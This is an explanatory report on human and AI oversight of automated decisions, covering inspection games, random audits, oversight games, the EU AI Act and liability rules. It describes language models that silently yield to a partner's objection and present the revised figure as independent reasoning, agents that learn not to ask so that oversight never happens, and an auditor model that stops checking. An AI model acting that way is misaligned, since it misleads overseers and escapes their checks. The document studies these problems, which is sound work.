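Compared with a neutral request to confirm the figure, an objection from the partner in charge of the audit significantly moved the average estimate in nine of the twelve settings. Objections from a fellow auditor and from a reviewer at another firm each did so in seven. Measured against the gap between management's figure and the team's expectation, the partner's effect was 1 point for GPT-6 Astra, which could easily be chance, 24 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 67 points for Gemma 4 with reasoning switched on.

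The client's chief financial officer had much less influence. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered an estimate when this officer called it too high, though Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in about a third of trials. Hinting at a promotion or a job with the client didn't make the models yield more in any setting. GPT-6 and Opus revised their estimates almost entirely towards a larger, more cautious reserve, whoever objected, while Sonnet, Haiku and Gemma revised theirs in both directions.

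When a model revised its figure after an objection, it usually worked out the new one afresh from the case file and didn't mention the objection. A benefits official who tells the software that an award looks too generous may therefore get back a lower award with a complete set of reasons and mistake it for independent agreement, so that the office counts one opinion as two. The results don't show that the revised estimates were worse, because the cases had no correct answer, and a partner's comment still has some value, since the partner supervises the work.

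Wang suggests telling models that an objection without evidence is a request for evidence and not a reason to revise, but didn't test this instruction. When Wang gave the models three documents as evidence for management's explanation, their estimates moved significantly towards management's figure in eleven of the twelve settings.

### Letting reviewers overrule only with evidence

An office could apply a similar rule to the reviewer and let officials overturn a proposal only if they can show what is wrong with it. Ali (2026) tested this in *Who May Overrule the Agent?* with two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, as reviewers. This study also had no human participants. In the main tests Ali supplied proposals of known quality, and in a later test the models also wrote the proposals.

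Each task offered seven options. The right choice was the one that did the most good overall among those that satisfied a fixed rule, such as a limit on how bad the outcome could be for one group. Ali applied two regimes to the same reviews. Under free overruling, the reviewer's recommendation always took effect. Under the evidence gate, it took effect only if the reviewer correctly showed from the task's data that the proposal broke the rule and that the replacement did not.

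When free to overrule, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. The gate necessarily prevented all of this damage, because correct proposals never break the rule. It also kept nearly all of the successful repairs to proposals that broke the rule.

The gate's drawback is that it blocks improvements to proposals that obey the rule but could do more good. This mattered little in the main set of tasks, because the reviewers rarely found the best option anyway. In a second set, about choosing public projects within a budget, the gate blocked 49 such improvements by Qwen and 84 by Mistral, out of 96 each. Among proposals that obeyed the rule in this second set, the gate performed better only if at least 46 percent were already the best option when Qwen was the reviewer, or 68 percent when Mistral was.

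Ali also tried giving reviewers an explicit choice to keep, replace or escalate each proposal. Qwen then kept all 48 correct proposals, but also 19 of the 48 that broke the rule. Mistral replaced all 48 correct ones. These are weak models by current standards, and people or stronger models would probably spoil fewer good proposals. But the trade-off doesn't depend on the models. A gate suits a benefits office whose software is usually right and whose errors show up in records. It is much less suitable if the most common fault is a lawful but needlessly harsh decision.

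### Following the process towards the wrong aim

Ali points out that a gate built on an incomplete rule can protect the wrong objective very reliably. Procedural review can do the same, as can audits that don't examine the software's objective. If an agency has tuned its software to refuse doubtful claims, more effort only makes the software better at refusing. This risk is the main reason to judge the content of decisions.

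Others make the same complaint about rules for AI agents, which act over many steps with little supervision. According to Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, oversight requirements often guarantee that someone was watching, but not that they were watching the right thing. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, treats audits after the fact as necessary but limited, because small mistakes can spread across several systems before anyone reconstructs them. It also recommends monitoring agents as they work and setting their task and permissions beforehand.

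Bubb and Warren, in *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review*, offer a reason to combine a zealous agency with a reviewer who judges its decisions. In their model, presidents appoint agency heads with more extreme views than their own because such people shirk less when gathering information. The president then has a more closely aligned official review the agency's decisions, which limits how far they drift from the president's preferences.

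Judging content moves decisions towards what the reviewer wants, which helps the public only if the reviewer's aims are closer to the public's than the agency's aims are. In the worked example, suppose the legislature wants every claimant to get exactly what their case calls for. When the official with a gap of 1.3 judges only effort, the legislature loses 0.3. When the official also judges amounts, the 30 percent of claimants who need $100 get nothing, and the legislature loses 0.6 if effort costs the agency 0.5, or 1.2 if it costs 1.

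## Random checks when effort cannot be seen

Procedural and substantive review both assume that the official can see something useful, such as a log or an amount, without investigating. In many offices, the official can only find out how careful the agency was by opening the file and checking it, and does not have time to do that for every claim.

In the wage-records example, a match costs the agency $4, a reversal costs it $20, and 5 percent of matched proposals, 25 percent of unmatched ones and 10 percent of decisions made by hand are wrong. Suppose the official can't tell from the log which claims the agency matched, but can find out by spending $1.50 worth of time on a claim. If a wrong decision does $100 of harm, catching an unmatched claim and sending it to the queue is worth $15 to the official. The official upholds every claim they don't check.

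Neither the official nor the agency can settle on one strategy. If the official checks every claim, the agency matches every claim to avoid reversals. The official then finds nothing and is better off not checking. Once the official stops, the agency can save $4 a claim by not matching any, which gives the official a reason to start checking again. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

### How often to check

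*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) sets out the simplest version. The system gains *g* by skipping the work and loses a larger amount, *p*, if it is caught. The reviewer loses *k* by checking and gains a larger amount, *r*, by catching the system. Each cell gives the system's payoff and then the reviewer's.

| | Reviewer checks | Reviewer doesn't check |
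|---|---|---|
| System skips the work | *g* − *p*, *r* − *k* | *g*, 0 |
| System does the work | 0, −*k* | 0, 0 |

If the system skips the work with probability *s*, a check earns the reviewer *sr* − *k* on average. If the reviewer checks with probability *c*, skipping earns the system *g* − *cp*. A party that sometimes does one thing and sometimes the other must be indifferent between them, or it would always choose the better one. Both expressions therefore equal zero, which gives

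*s* = *k*/*r* and *c* = *g*/*p*.

In this mixed equilibrium, each side acts at random with fixed probabilities, and neither gains by changing its own. In the benefits office, the agency skips 1.5/15, or 10 percent, of the matches, and the official checks 4/20, or 20 percent, of the claims.

About 6.7 percent of decisions are then wrong. A log that showed every match would reduce this to 5 percent. If the official could not check at all, every claim would go to the queue, as in the earlier example without a log, and 10 percent of decisions would be wrong.

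The official would do better by making a binding promise to check a fixed share of claims. If the agency knew that the official would always check 21 percent of claims, it would match them all. Errors and checks together would then cost the official about $5.32 per claim, compared with $7 in the mixed equilibrium. But once the agency matches every claim, each check wastes $1.50, so the official will stop checking if free to do so. The office can prevent this by removing the choice, for instance by having a program pick the claims at random and a manager confirm that the official checked them.

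*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) used a fixed rate of this kind in an experiment with language models. A model played a trader seeking approval from a risk manager, who audited at a rate of 30 percent. The spot checks kept outcomes about as safe as full audits did, even when the trader's gain from cheating exceeded the expected penalty, so deterrence can't be the whole explanation. The risk manager also applied a cautious approval rule, which presumably stopped some bad proposals.

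### The paradox of penalties

In the mixed equilibrium, a larger penalty for reversals does not make the agency more careful. If a reversal costs it $40 instead of $20, the official checks 10 percent of claims instead of 20 percent, and the agency still skips 10 percent of the matches. Decisions get slightly worse, with 6.85 percent wrong, because the official catches fewer of the unmatched claims.

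Tsebelis (1989) proved this result for police and speeding drivers in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*. A higher fine makes drivers slow down at first, but the police then have less to do and patrol less, until drivers speed as often as before. Rewarding drivers for obeying the law has the same effect because it also changes only their payoffs. Reducing violations requires changing the police's payoffs. In the benefits office, halving the cost of a check to 75 cents would cut skipped matches from 10 to 5 percent.

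Tsebelis calls the usual reasoning the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone on his island. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as fixed, because the decision doesn't affect the weather. A driver who treats the chance of meeting a patrol as fixed overlooks that the police respond to how drivers behave.

The paradox depends on the reviewer's freedom to respond. If the office fixes its checking rate in advance, a higher penalty is useful. At $40 per reversal, checking just over 10 percent of claims is enough to make the agency match them all.

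Rauhut and Junker tested the exact prediction on 196 people in a Leipzig laboratory. Participants earned money in a quiz, and some could then steal from one another. A theft brought the thief 5 points. Each potential thief faced an inspector, who could pay 5 points to check and earned 10 for catching a theft. The fine was 6 points in 15 rounds and 25 points in another 15, and the order varied. In theory, the higher fine should have cut inspections from 83 to 20 percent and left thefts at 50 percent.

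Inspections fell, but by less than predicted, and thefts fell too. The fine affected thefts more than inspections. Under the high fine, inspectors checked more often than the theory predicts, so stealing was not worth the risk and people were right to avoid it. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people don't reason as strategically as the theory assumes. Fifteen rounds may also be too few for inspectors to learn that checking is no longer worthwhile. An official who reviews the same software for years has plenty of time to learn this.

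*Does Punishment Matter?* changes the game in Tsebelis's model to fit findings from British criminal justice. In the revised version, harsher punishment may reduce offending, though less reliably than incentives for law-abiding people. The result that penalties have no effect on offending is therefore fragile. The prediction that reviewers check less when penalties rise has better support. It matters for any office that increases fines on a vendor and assumes its own staff will keep checking as before.

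### A solver and an auditor

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, by four researchers at Princeton, applies the inspection game to the training of language models. One model, the solver, answers a question. Another, the auditor, decides whether to send the answer for a full check. The game has these parts:

- Ω is the solver's extra gain from a bad answer, for instance because training on human approval has rewarded persuasive errors.
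- r_A is the solver's reward when a check finds the answer good or nobody checks. r_M is its lower reward when a check finds the answer bad.
- r_catch is the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer, r_audit is the cost of any check, and r_fp is an extra penalty for checking a good answer.

If the auditor checks with probability p_audit, good behaviour benefits the solver when

p_audit(r_A − r_M) > Ω.

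If the solver behaves well with probability p_good, a check benefits the auditor when

r_catch − r_audit > p_good(r_catch + r_fp).

Replacing each inequality with an equals sign gives the mixed equilibrium:

p_good = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp),

p_audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

Suppose the auditor's reward for a catch, r_catch, is 10, with r_audit = 1, r_fp = 2, Ω = 1 and a gap of 5 between r_A and r_M. The solver then behaves well 75 percent of the time, and the auditor checks 20 percent of answers. Doubling the gap to 10 halves checking to 10 percent but doesn't change how often the solver behaves well. Raising r_catch from 10 to 22 would increase good behaviour to 87.5 percent. Planted errors could also keep the auditor checking.

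Imperfect checks have to be more frequent. Suppose the solver produces the opposite of what it aimed for 10 percent of the time, and a check flags 80 percent of bad answers as bad, but also 20 percent of good ones. The checking rate that makes the solver indifferent rises from 20 percent to about 42 percent, because a bad answer is less likely to bring a penalty and a good one can now bring one too.

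Training may never settle at the equilibrium. If the solver behaves well 80 percent of the time, the auditor learns to check less. When checks fall below 20 percent, the solver's behaviour gets worse, the auditor learns to check more, and the cycle can repeat. Tsebelis had argued that people who copy whatever worked best would arrive at the equilibrium, but later research on learning in games, which the Princeton paper cites, found such cycles. The researchers therefore propose changing the rewards during training to hold the models near a point where the solver behaves well and the auditor rarely needs to check. No fixed rewards make that point an equilibrium as long as the solver gains anything extra from bad answers.

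### The training experiment

The Princeton researchers tried this on programming problems, using two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor read the program and either wrote one test meant to expose a fault or declined. Hidden tests then showed whether the program was correct.

Training ran for 80 rounds on about 3,600 problems, and each round updated the solver and then the auditor. Before each round, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards. For example, some sets encouraged the solver to decline, and others penalised the auditor more for missed faults. The controller favoured sets that had recently led to good results but kept trying the others. It scored results on a separate scale based on what the designers wanted: 1 for a correct program, 0.5 for a fault the auditor caught, 0.1 for declining,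 −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a fault that nobody caught.

The paper counts any incorrect program as a hallucination. The table shows these as a share of all responses, including refusals, on 200 problems kept out of training.

| Training method | Incorrect programs |
|---|---|
| Changing rewards, at the start | 61.9% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |
| Both trained, fixed rewards for right and wrong | 60.8% |
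| Both trained, fixed detailed rewards | 59.8% |
| Both trained, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The last figure is 52 percent lower than the best of the three baselines. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate test, the figure fell from 84.0 percent with fixed rewards for right and wrong to 56.8 percent, a 32 percent reduction.

Much of this improvement came from declining to answer. A solver can avoid errors just by declining almost every problem. When the researchers trained a solver by itself and gave it a small reward for declining, it declined 97.5 percent of the time and made almost no errors. The solver with changing rewards was more selective. When the researchers forced it to answer the held-out problems it had declined, it failed 86 percent of them, compared with 58 percent of all problems. But on LiveCodeBench it solved fewer problems overall than the solver with fixed rewards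 for right and wrong, and scored lower on the designers' own scale than the untrained model. The researchers ran each method only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

The run with fixed detailed rewards is the most relevant to the theory, because partway through training the auditor declined to write a test 99.7 percent of the time. The researchers explain that the solver had improved, so checking was no longer worthwhile. That can't be the full explanation, since this solver still got about 60 percent of the held-out problems wrong, which left the auditor plenty to find. Another possible cause is the reward scheme. The auditor gained 1 for a catch and lost 2 for an invalid test, so a small model that often wrote invalid tests did better by not writing any. An official who would get into trouble for a badly argued objection has a similar reason to raise none.

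### A system that can ask for help

Inspection games assume that the system gains when nobody is checking. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) instead models a system and a person whose interests largely coincide and who must work out together when oversight is worth the effort. At each step, the system has a proposed action and chooses either to play, which means acting by itself, or to ask. At the same time, the person chooses either to trust or to oversee. If the system asks and the person oversees, the person can substitute another action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

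The main result requires the interaction to be a potential game. This means that a single function Φ, called the potential, tracks both parties' incentives: whenever one of them changes strategy alone, its payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ. Each payoff then has two parts:

system's payoff = Φ + a term that depends only on the person's strategy,

person's payoff = Φ + a term that depends only on the system's strategy.

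Overman and Bayati also assume that the person's second term never falls when the system acts instead of asking, so being asked never benefits the person except through its effect on Φ. They prove that if the system gains by acting instead of asking, the person does not lose.

The proof relies on the person's strategy staying the same when the system switches from asking to acting. The system's second term therefore doesn't change, so its whole gain must come from Φ. The person receives the same gain in Φ, plus a change in their own second term that by assumption isn't negative. For example, if Φ rises by 3 and the person saves 1 by not having to answer, the person gains 4. The guarantee fails if being asked is good for the person in itself. If answering keeps an official in practice and that is worth a net 5 to them, the same switch leaves them worse off by 2.

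An inspection game can't satisfy the first assumption. Each move in its cycle, from matching to not checking to skipping to checking, benefits the party that makes it, so each would have to raise Φ. After a full cycle, Φ would have to be higher than at the start, even though the situation is the same.

The simplest way to create a potential game is to give both parties the same reward, as Overman and Bayati do in their experiments. The guarantee is then almost trivial, since whatever benefits one party benefits the other equally. A developer can match the rewards when training a model, but an agency can't do so for a vendor that saves money by skipping tests. A weaker guarantee covers small disagreements. If each party's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, the person can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current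 one. At γ = 0.99 this limit is 400κ, so even slight disagreements could do a lot of harm over a long task.

The main experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant works with tools such as email, payment services or a smart lock, and the user's instructions leave out something important. In one scenario, the user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. A 30-billion-parameter language model played the assistant, and a separately trained copy played the person. Both received the same reward, which penalised harm and included a small penalty for asking and overseeing.

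Over ten training runs, the assistant learned to ask at 99.4 percent of risky steps and 3.9 percent of safe ones. The copy playing the person learned to oversee at 99.8 and 2.7 percent, respectively. The test scenarios were not used in training. These results are close to the ideal pattern, but the researchers had decided in advance which steps were risky and built those risks into the rewards. The experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate under those conditions, but not how tired people would behave as overseers.

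The design's main weakness is that the person can't intervene unless the system asks. Overman and Bayati chose this deliberately, to represent settings where forced intervention is too expensive or impossible and to isolate the system's reasons for deferring. As a result, a system that has learned not to ask faces no oversight, however worried the person is. Random checks protect against this because they happen whether or not the system asks.

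### From the off switch to private information

The Oversight Game extends the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017 to study when a machine would let a person switch it off. As Overman and Bayati describe the result, the machine would do so only if it were unsure of its own goals and treated the person's choice as evidence about those goals.

Suppose the benefits software estimates that a letter has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Sending it without review is worth 2 on average. If an official who knows the answer reviews each letter and stops the bad ones, the average rises to 6. Review would add nothing if the software put the chance that the letter was good at 100 percent. With the original estimate, it would also add nothing if the official misjudged 40 percent of letters, because the average with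 review would then be 2.

The system often has information that the person lacks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models a system with private information about how good its proposal is and a person who privately knows what they value. In one example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf, which is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is faulty. The robot's sensors show a fault. The operator can't read them and puts the chance of a fault at 30 percent, so the grab looks worth 49 on average and she would allow it even if the robot asked. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load will probably fall.

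The robot and the operator would both gain if she treated every request as a warning. The robot estimates a 50 percent chance that the operator's priorities would lead her to stop the grab. When the shelf is faulty, asking therefore saves 420 on average at a cost of 100, a net gain of 320. Faults occur 30 percent of the time, so treating requests as warnings is worth an average of 96 per proposal.

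The failure arises partly because Tong's operator decides whether she is willing to step in before she learns whether the robot has asked, so the request can't inform her decision. Over repeated rounds, she can learn from accidents and from the robot's earlier requests. But a request is a useful warning only if the system makes it selectively, and the coding agents ask for permission constantly.

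### Which cases deserve a check

If the system can't be relied on to request review, the reviewer has to decide which cases to check. In decision theory, the value of a check is the chance that the decision is wrong, times the chance that the check reveals the error, times the harm avoided. A less doubtful case can therefore be more worth checking if an error would do more harm. Suppose seasonal workers' claims are wrong 10 percent of the time and each error does $500 of harm, while disability claims are wrong 2 percent of the time and each error does $5,000 of harm. A perfect check is then worth $50 on a seasonal worker's claim and $100 on a disability claim.

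The same reasoning can help an official decide what to check within a single file. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of an AI's assessment a person should redo. In their linear model, the value of a human judgment on one aspect depends on how much that aspect matters to the final decision and how uncertain it remains after the AI has assessed it. An official should therefore skip both facts the software reports reliably, even important ones, and doubtful facts that would not affect the result.

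Tan and colleagues tested this on about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. A language model assessed each paper on ten aspects, such as novelty and soundness, and a selection rule chose which assessments to supplement with human ones. The method predicted the final review scores about as well as full human review did, using 20 to 30 percent of the human information. Simple selection rules worked about as well as complicated ones.

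Such rules assume that the AI's errors don't depend on how people check them. This is reasonable for a fixed model, but an agency or vendor can respond to the checks, and ignoring that response is the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Suppose an office handles 1,000 claims, half of them from seasonal workers, and has time for 210 checks. If the office spreads the checks at random, the agency faces a 21 percent chance of a check on every claim and matches them all. If the office checks only seasonal claims and the agency finds out, the agency stops matching the other 500. The error rate on those claims rises from 5 to 25 percent, adding 100 wrong decisions.

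Targeted checks can also fail when the system isn't acting strategically. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites a 2026 finding that random checks can work better than checking the cases where AI agents are least confident, if the agents' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy and they tend to be overconfident on the same cases.

The Princeton researchers suggest combining the two methods, though they didn't test the combination. A reviewer does a low-effort screen, and every answer they find suspicious gets a full check, along with a random share of the rest. Neither the system nor the reviewer knows in advance which answers will be in that share, so a reviewer who doesn't flag errors can't hide them for long.

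The random share also lets the office estimate its overall error rate. Suppose the screener flags 500 of 10,000 claims and full checks find 100 of them wrong. The office also checks a random 5 percent of the remaining 9,500 claims and finds 10 errors. Each of those errors represents about 20 among the unflagged claims, so the estimate is 200 errors there and 300 in total, or 3 percent of all claims. An estimate based on the flagged claims alone would have been 20 percent. The 3 percent figure is rough, because one more error in the random sample would have raised the estimated total by 20.

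## Laws and liability rules that shape how reviewers behave

An office that wants to use random checks or planted errors must do so within the law. Some laws require a person to take part in automated decisions, and liability rules determine who pays when that person misses an error. Each rule is based on an assumption about how reviewers behave, but some rules tend to make reviewers behave differently.

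### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. *Article 14*, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system.

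This describes a conditional reviewer, who follows sound output and overrides the rest. But the provider only has to make such review possible, so its software can comply fully even if the official using it never opens the log. Another article requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement also concerns what overseers are able to do.

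Awareness of automation bias addresses only one of the reasons reviewers defer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness also does nothing about rational neglect, because it doesn't make checking more worthwhile for the official.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work. Two reviewers should catch more false matches than one would, but each has less reason to check. Suppose 1 percent of matches are false, a check costs $1, and each reviewer earns a bonus when the final result is correct. For a reviewer working alone, checking is worthwhile if the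 bonus is $100. If a colleague already catches 60 percent of the false matches, the required bonus rises to $250.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set its start date at December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and credit scoring, and at August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterward, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. A private lender that installs its credit-scoring software before December 2, 2027 can therefore stay outside the rules until it changes the design significantly, which gives it a reason to put off improvements.

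### A signature, a score and Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency can easily avoid it by involving a person. If a real review costs $10 and a signature costs 10 cents, and either one takes the decision outside Article 22, the agency will prefer the signature. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, warns of this incentive to add superficial review. The rule rests on the assumption that a person who takes part will exercise judgment,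 but it can produce a reviewer who defers to the system. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that oversight must be more than "a token gesture".

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another gap by ruling that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score for a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. When she asked how the score worked, SCHUFA gave a general outline and withheld the details as a trade secret, arguing that the lender had made the decision. If the court had accepted that argument, the lender would have been unable to explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would not have had to.

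Under this ruling, SCHUFA can fall under Article 22 if a lender's staff defer to its score, even though SCHUFA does not employ them. Companies that produce scores therefore have a reason to ask their customers for evidence that they also use their own judgment.

A record of rulings is poor evidence that reviewers are independent, because a lender could create that appearance by having staff disagree with the software at random. Suppose the software gets 5 decisions in 100 wrong and the staff reverse 5 at random. On average they correct 0.25 errors and reverse 4.75 correct decisions, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 5 to 9.5.

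The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early draft from the member states had dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks with the European Parliament would wait until Parliament had agreed its own position. The existing Article 22 remains in force.

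### Washington's "meaningful" review

Washington State passed a law in 2020 that lets state and local agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions are "subject to meaningful human review". Green counts it among the policies that expect reviewers to have the competence and authority to override the software.

Like Article 14, the law appears to assume a conditional reviewer. Requiring competence and authority excludes a clerk who has to sign whatever arrives, but it still allows a trained officer to confirm every match despite being free to reject any of them. London police had that freedom when they tested live facial recognition, and according to research that Green cites, they judged matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

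### Green's case against human oversight policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that laws like these can do harm. The argument has four steps:

1. Governments justify using an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it.
2. People cannot reliably provide that oversight.
3. The requirement therefore makes flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them.
4. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person at the desk, and the vendor and the agency escape it.

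Green supports the first step with a survey of 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about American risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion and seven call for meaningful human input. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin, for example, accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing, reasoning that judges keep their discretion. Green looked for documents that discuss human oversight, and chose the two kinds of risk assessment because they were controversial. The survey therefore shows that this justification is common, but not how often governments rely on it.

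The second step is too strong. Green has plenty of evidence of poor oversight, including American judges who often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and who treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. But Green also notes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, cite a 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues in which social workers showed no significant automation bias. Reviewers also stop checking when they gain too little from it, so some failures come from their working conditions. A weaker premise, that people usually don't provide good oversight under the conditions they are given, is enough for Green's argument, because few of these policies require better conditions.

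Whether the third step follows depends on what the government would have done without the requirement. Suppose software is wrong on 15 percent of claims and caseworkers deciding by hand are wrong on 10 percent. A legislature that expects reviewers to catch 60 percent of the software's errors, leaving 6 percent of decisions wrong, may approve the software for that reason. If reviewers catch only 20 percent, 12 percent of decisions are wrong, and claimants would have been better off without the software. But if the agency would have used the software anyway, these reviewers still help by reducing wrong decisions from 15 to 12 percent.

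Northpointe, the company that developed the COMPAS risk score, acknowledged that the score could be wrong and wrote that staff should be encouraged to override it where appropriate. This advice is reasonable, but it also makes staff responsible for catching the company's errors. Liability law determines whether the company has to pay for those errors.

Green proposes that an agency that wants to use an algorithm should have to show in writing that it suits the decision and respects fundamental rights, and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed this justification and approved it through a democratic process. In the example, the agency would need evidence that its officials catch at least a third of the software's errors, the level at which the software and its reviewers together do as well as caseworkers.

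In effect, this adds a conditional reviewer who rules once on the whole arrangement, much as a court would under deference to audit. It gives the agency a reason to find out whether its officials can do the job. But a short trial with fresh officials could overstate their ability, because they might catch fewer problems as a session goes on, as Anthropic's paid testers did.

### Regulating the whole arrangement

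Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, share Green's doubts about adding a person to fix a machine's faults. Lawmakers who rely on old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" expect a combination to have the strengths of both. Crootof, Kaminski and Price call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists. A person and a machine working together can fail in new ways, for instance if the machine handles the routine cases and leaves the person out of practice for the hard ones.

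They also point out that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. They list nine roles, including keeping things running when the system fails, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. An official who listens to a claimant and explains a refusal may serve the claimant's dignity without finding a mistake. If a law doesn't state what the reviewer is for, nobody can tell whether the review has worked.

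Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the technology, the people and the organisation around them as one system, as they already do with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. In the benefits office, such rules might limit how many files an official handles in a day, or require planted errors to test whether officials catch them. These rules would address causes of neglect that a duty to provide an override button does not.

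### The case for human review

The best reply to Green is to accept that people are poor at checking every file and to give them fewer files that are more likely to contain errors. *How AI Can Learn From the Law*, for example, proposes that human experts review algorithmic decisions only on appeal.

Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims and is wrong about 50 of them. If 60 percent of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, and 10 percent of the others do, the official gets 125 appeals, of which 30, or 24 percent, are justified, compared with 5 percent of all refusals. If each check costs $1, the bonus needed to make checking worthwhile falls from $20 to about $4. Claimants also often have information that the software lacked, such as why a letter arrived late.

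Green answers that appeals put the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, and many of them lack the means or knowledge to appeal. In the example, 20 wrongly refused claimants never appeal. If the agency saves money on refusals, the rule may also lead it to refuse people who are unlikely to appeal, and an official who sees only appeals would not notice. Reviewing a random sample of unappealed refusals would help the official detect this.

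### Making the reviewer pay for mistakes

Liability can turn the same official into a different kind of reviewer. Suppose an official thinks a proposal has a chance *q* of being wrong. Upholding a wrong proposal costs the official *U*, and overturning a right one costs *R*. The official does better to overturn if

*qU* > (1 − *q*)*R*.

An official who reviews software's proposals may face a penalty *U* for upholding a wrong proposal and a penalty *R* for overturning a right one. If the two penalties are equal, the official overturns only proposals that are more likely wrong than right. If the law protects anyone who follows the software, *U* is zero and the official defers to every proposal. If *U* is 19 times *R*, the official overturns any proposal with more than a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and so is skeptical of software that can't get the chance of error down to 5 percent.

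An official who can investigate before deciding may respond to liability by checking more. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, find that making operators of AI systems liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the systems, since otherwise they pay for errors without doing anything to prevent them.

### When the reviewer overrates the machine

Obidzinski and Oytana model how liability affects both the reviewer and the maker of the software. In a medical version of their model, the moves are:

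1. The law sets the share of the damages, α, that a doctor pays for harm from a wrong decision. The maker of the software pays the rest.
2. The maker chooses how accurate to make the software, and sets a price.
3. The doctor buys it and sees its prediction of whether a patient is ill.
4. If the prediction is that the patient is ill, the doctor chooses how hard to investigate whether treatment would help.
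5. The doctor treats the patient unless the investigation shows that treatment would be useless.

The software and the doctor therefore supply different information. The doctor's effort still limits the harm from wrong predictions, because the doctor finds that some of the healthy patients the software flags would not benefit from treatment even if they were sick.

Let *v* be the chance that treatment would help if the patient were ill, *D* the harm from treating a healthy patient, and *q̂* the software's error rate as the doctor perceives it. The doctor investigates until the cost of slightly more effort equals

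α*q̂*(1 − *v*)*D*.

A doctor who pays a smaller share of the damages investigates less. A doctor who overrates the software also investigates less, because the doctor's estimate of its error rate, *q̂*, is too low.

If the doctor judges the software's accuracy correctly, the best liability rule makes the doctor pay for all the harm from errors. The doctor then investigates the right amount and is willing to pay the full value of any improvement in the software's accuracy. The maker can charge for that value, so it also invests the right amount in accuracy.

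If the doctor overrates the software, the maker may invest too little or too much in improving it, because the doctor's beliefs determine what the doctor will pay. For example, if the doctor perceives only 40 percent of the software's errors, the doctor will pay only 40 percent of what an improvement is worth, and the maker invests too little. If the doctor thinks accuracy is rising faster than it is, the maker invests too much.

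The table works through an example with these figures:

- Half of all patients are ill. Treatment would help half of those, for a gain of 40 each.
- Treating a healthy patient does harm of 100.
- Investigating with intensity *s* costs 10*s*².
- Bringing the error rate down from 50 percent to *q* costs the maker 67(0.5 − *q*)².

| Who pays the damages | Doctor's view of the software | Error rate the maker chooses | Doctor's effort | Total loss to society |
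|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | correct | 10% | 0.24 | 16.4 |
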